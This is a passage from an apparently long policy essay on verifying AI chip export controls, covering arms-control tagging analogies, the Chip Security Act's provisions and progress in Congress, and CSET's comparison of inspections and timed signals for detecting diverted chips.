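This evidence can show the type of chips that no holder presented, but not their location. A Blackwell pattern does not show that anyone smuggled a Blackwell chip, because Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The pattern also does not show how many chips the developer had. A developer who wants to avoid detection can generate the initial numbers on different hardware or keep the finished model private.

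### A rule that makes one find enough

Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem with undeclared weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, monitored each other's nuclear forces. Under some treaties they relied on satellites to track ready-to-use weapons. Under others they also declared the number, type and location of the weapons the treaty limited, and each side checked the other's declarations with satellites and on-site inspections.

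A count can be hard to check even with inspections. If a treaty allows 1,000 missiles and an inspector sees 40 at one base, he has learned almost nothing about whether the total is 1,000 or 1,100. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989), Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin proposed giving each side as many tags as the treaty allowed weapons and requiring it to attach one to each weapon. Finding a single untagged weapon would then be enough to show a violation, whatever the total.

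A missing tag proves that a weapon found by chance is illegal, although tags do not help an inspector find it. A cheater therefore has to keep every illegal weapon hidden all the time. The same could apply to AI chips, which customs officers, repair shops, second-hand buyers and researchers such as Lava come across by chance. Applying the proposal to chips is an inference from arms control, and it would need several things that do not exist yet.

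A tag that only marked a chip as legal would not be enough, because a smuggled H100 is a genuine chip with a genuine identity and would still carry its factory tag in Shenzhen. The equivalent of an untagged missile is a chip with no current registry entry for the place where it is found. The registry would therefore have to be complete and up to date, or honest owners who forgot to report a move would be in violation.

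The tag would also have to be hard to copy or transfer, for the reasons that made stickers useless in the Supermicro case.

Owners of older chips would have to register them by a set date, after which any unregistered chip would be illegal. Asking how owners got their chips would scare away people with smuggled ones, whose registration matters most, but not asking would let smuggled chips be recorded as legitimate. An amnesty might still be worthwhile, because it would establish where those chips are now and make later movements easier to spot. But honest owners who missed the deadline would look the same as smugglers.

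Finally, a rule against unregistered chips has to apply where the chip is. The superpowers could agree to treat an untagged missile as a violation because both had signed the treaty. China has made no such promise about US export controls, and selling the chips there is legal. An unregistered chip in Shenzhen could help American investigators trace its last known owner, but keeping it there would not break a local rule. The government of Malaysia or Singapore could adopt the rule on its own.

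Parties to a treaty could supply what inspectors lack. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still finds that governments could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances. Existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements, but others would need major investment in verification equipment.

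### The Chip Security Act

Senator Elizabeth Warren said in December 2026 that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. She was describing several bills, including the Chip Security Act. The Act's tags would be weaker than Fetter and Garwin's. It would require a way to check exported chips, but it has no general rule making unregistered chips illegal.

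*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Commerce would choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. The examples include timed signals and periodic on-site audits.

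According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about possible diversion and Commerce to study additional safeguards.

The requirement's wording leaves gaps. A chip already installed abroad seems to fall outside it until somebody moves or sells the chip, so much of the older stock would stay unchecked. A smuggler who buys chips in the United States and secretly exports them will not add the mechanism, although manufacturers might choose to put it on every chip they make.

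Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects mainly to the word "periodic" because an audit on a predictable date gives the holder time to move things. To be useful, an inspection has to come at random or at very short notice. The criticism is fair, but Commerce could fix the problem in its own rules, since "periodic" does not require advance notice.

The Act does not require companies to disable silent chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could apparently still add such a mechanism voluntarily.

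The bill has come close to passing. Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced the House version six days later. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it by 11 November 2026, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed to enter the final defence package. People familiar with the talks said the text had changed little.

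As of 4 December 2026 the Act was not yet law. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, but the Act was still in the bill after the negotiations in which administrations usually lobby for final changes. If the one-year deadline is kept, Commerce would have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's objection that the requirements are new, unproven and potentially unworkable is partly right. Developers have demonstrated timed signals on the H100, but a demonstration with a willing owner is weak evidence of how the system would perform against thousands of holders who may want to defeat it. The claim that the requirements may be unworkable is harder to defend. Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign customers, and the House text requires verification only "to the maximum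 extent practicable", with techniques that are feasible at the time, and allows ordinary audits. This flexibility means Commerce could also choose a method that is convenient for companies but easy for smugglers to evade.

### Inspections, sworn statements and signals

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares methods of tracking chips. In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise says they looked at five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory-management tools and geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

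Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. CSET's assessment of mail-in inspections counts against the CNAS plan described earlier, in which owners mail randomly chosen chips to an American office.

Sworn statements, which press accounts list among the bill's options, are not one of the five categories. They would probably do badly by CSET's criteria, since a statement records the holder's claim without any check on it. But they cost little, and prosecutors can charge a holder who makes a false one. That risk may worry a cloud company's finance director, but it is unlikely to worry the owner of a shell company that will close within months.

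CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that qualified, estimating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signals in any scenario. However, a simulation cannot show how smugglers would really respond, and Feldgoise says that timed signals have serious limitations. CSET recommends relying mainly on signals and adding a small number of physical inspections, according to its *export controls* page.

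IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls on-site inspections effective but labour-intensive. It suggests that independent auditors accredited by BIS could carry out some of the checks, but no accreditation system exists yet.

In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, using signals to choose which chips to inspect could greatly reduce the number of visits an inspector needs. Of those chips, 9,405 answer from the right area, leaving 595 silent ones, of which 100 are diverted. If the inspector visits 17 of the silent chips at random, he has about a 95% chance of finding that a chip is missing. He would need 300 visits for the same chance if he sampled the whole list. If dummies pass inspection nine times out of ten, he needs about 180 visits instead of 3,000. This advantage disappears if the diverter has extracted the keys, because the diverted chips would then seem to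 answer from the right area.
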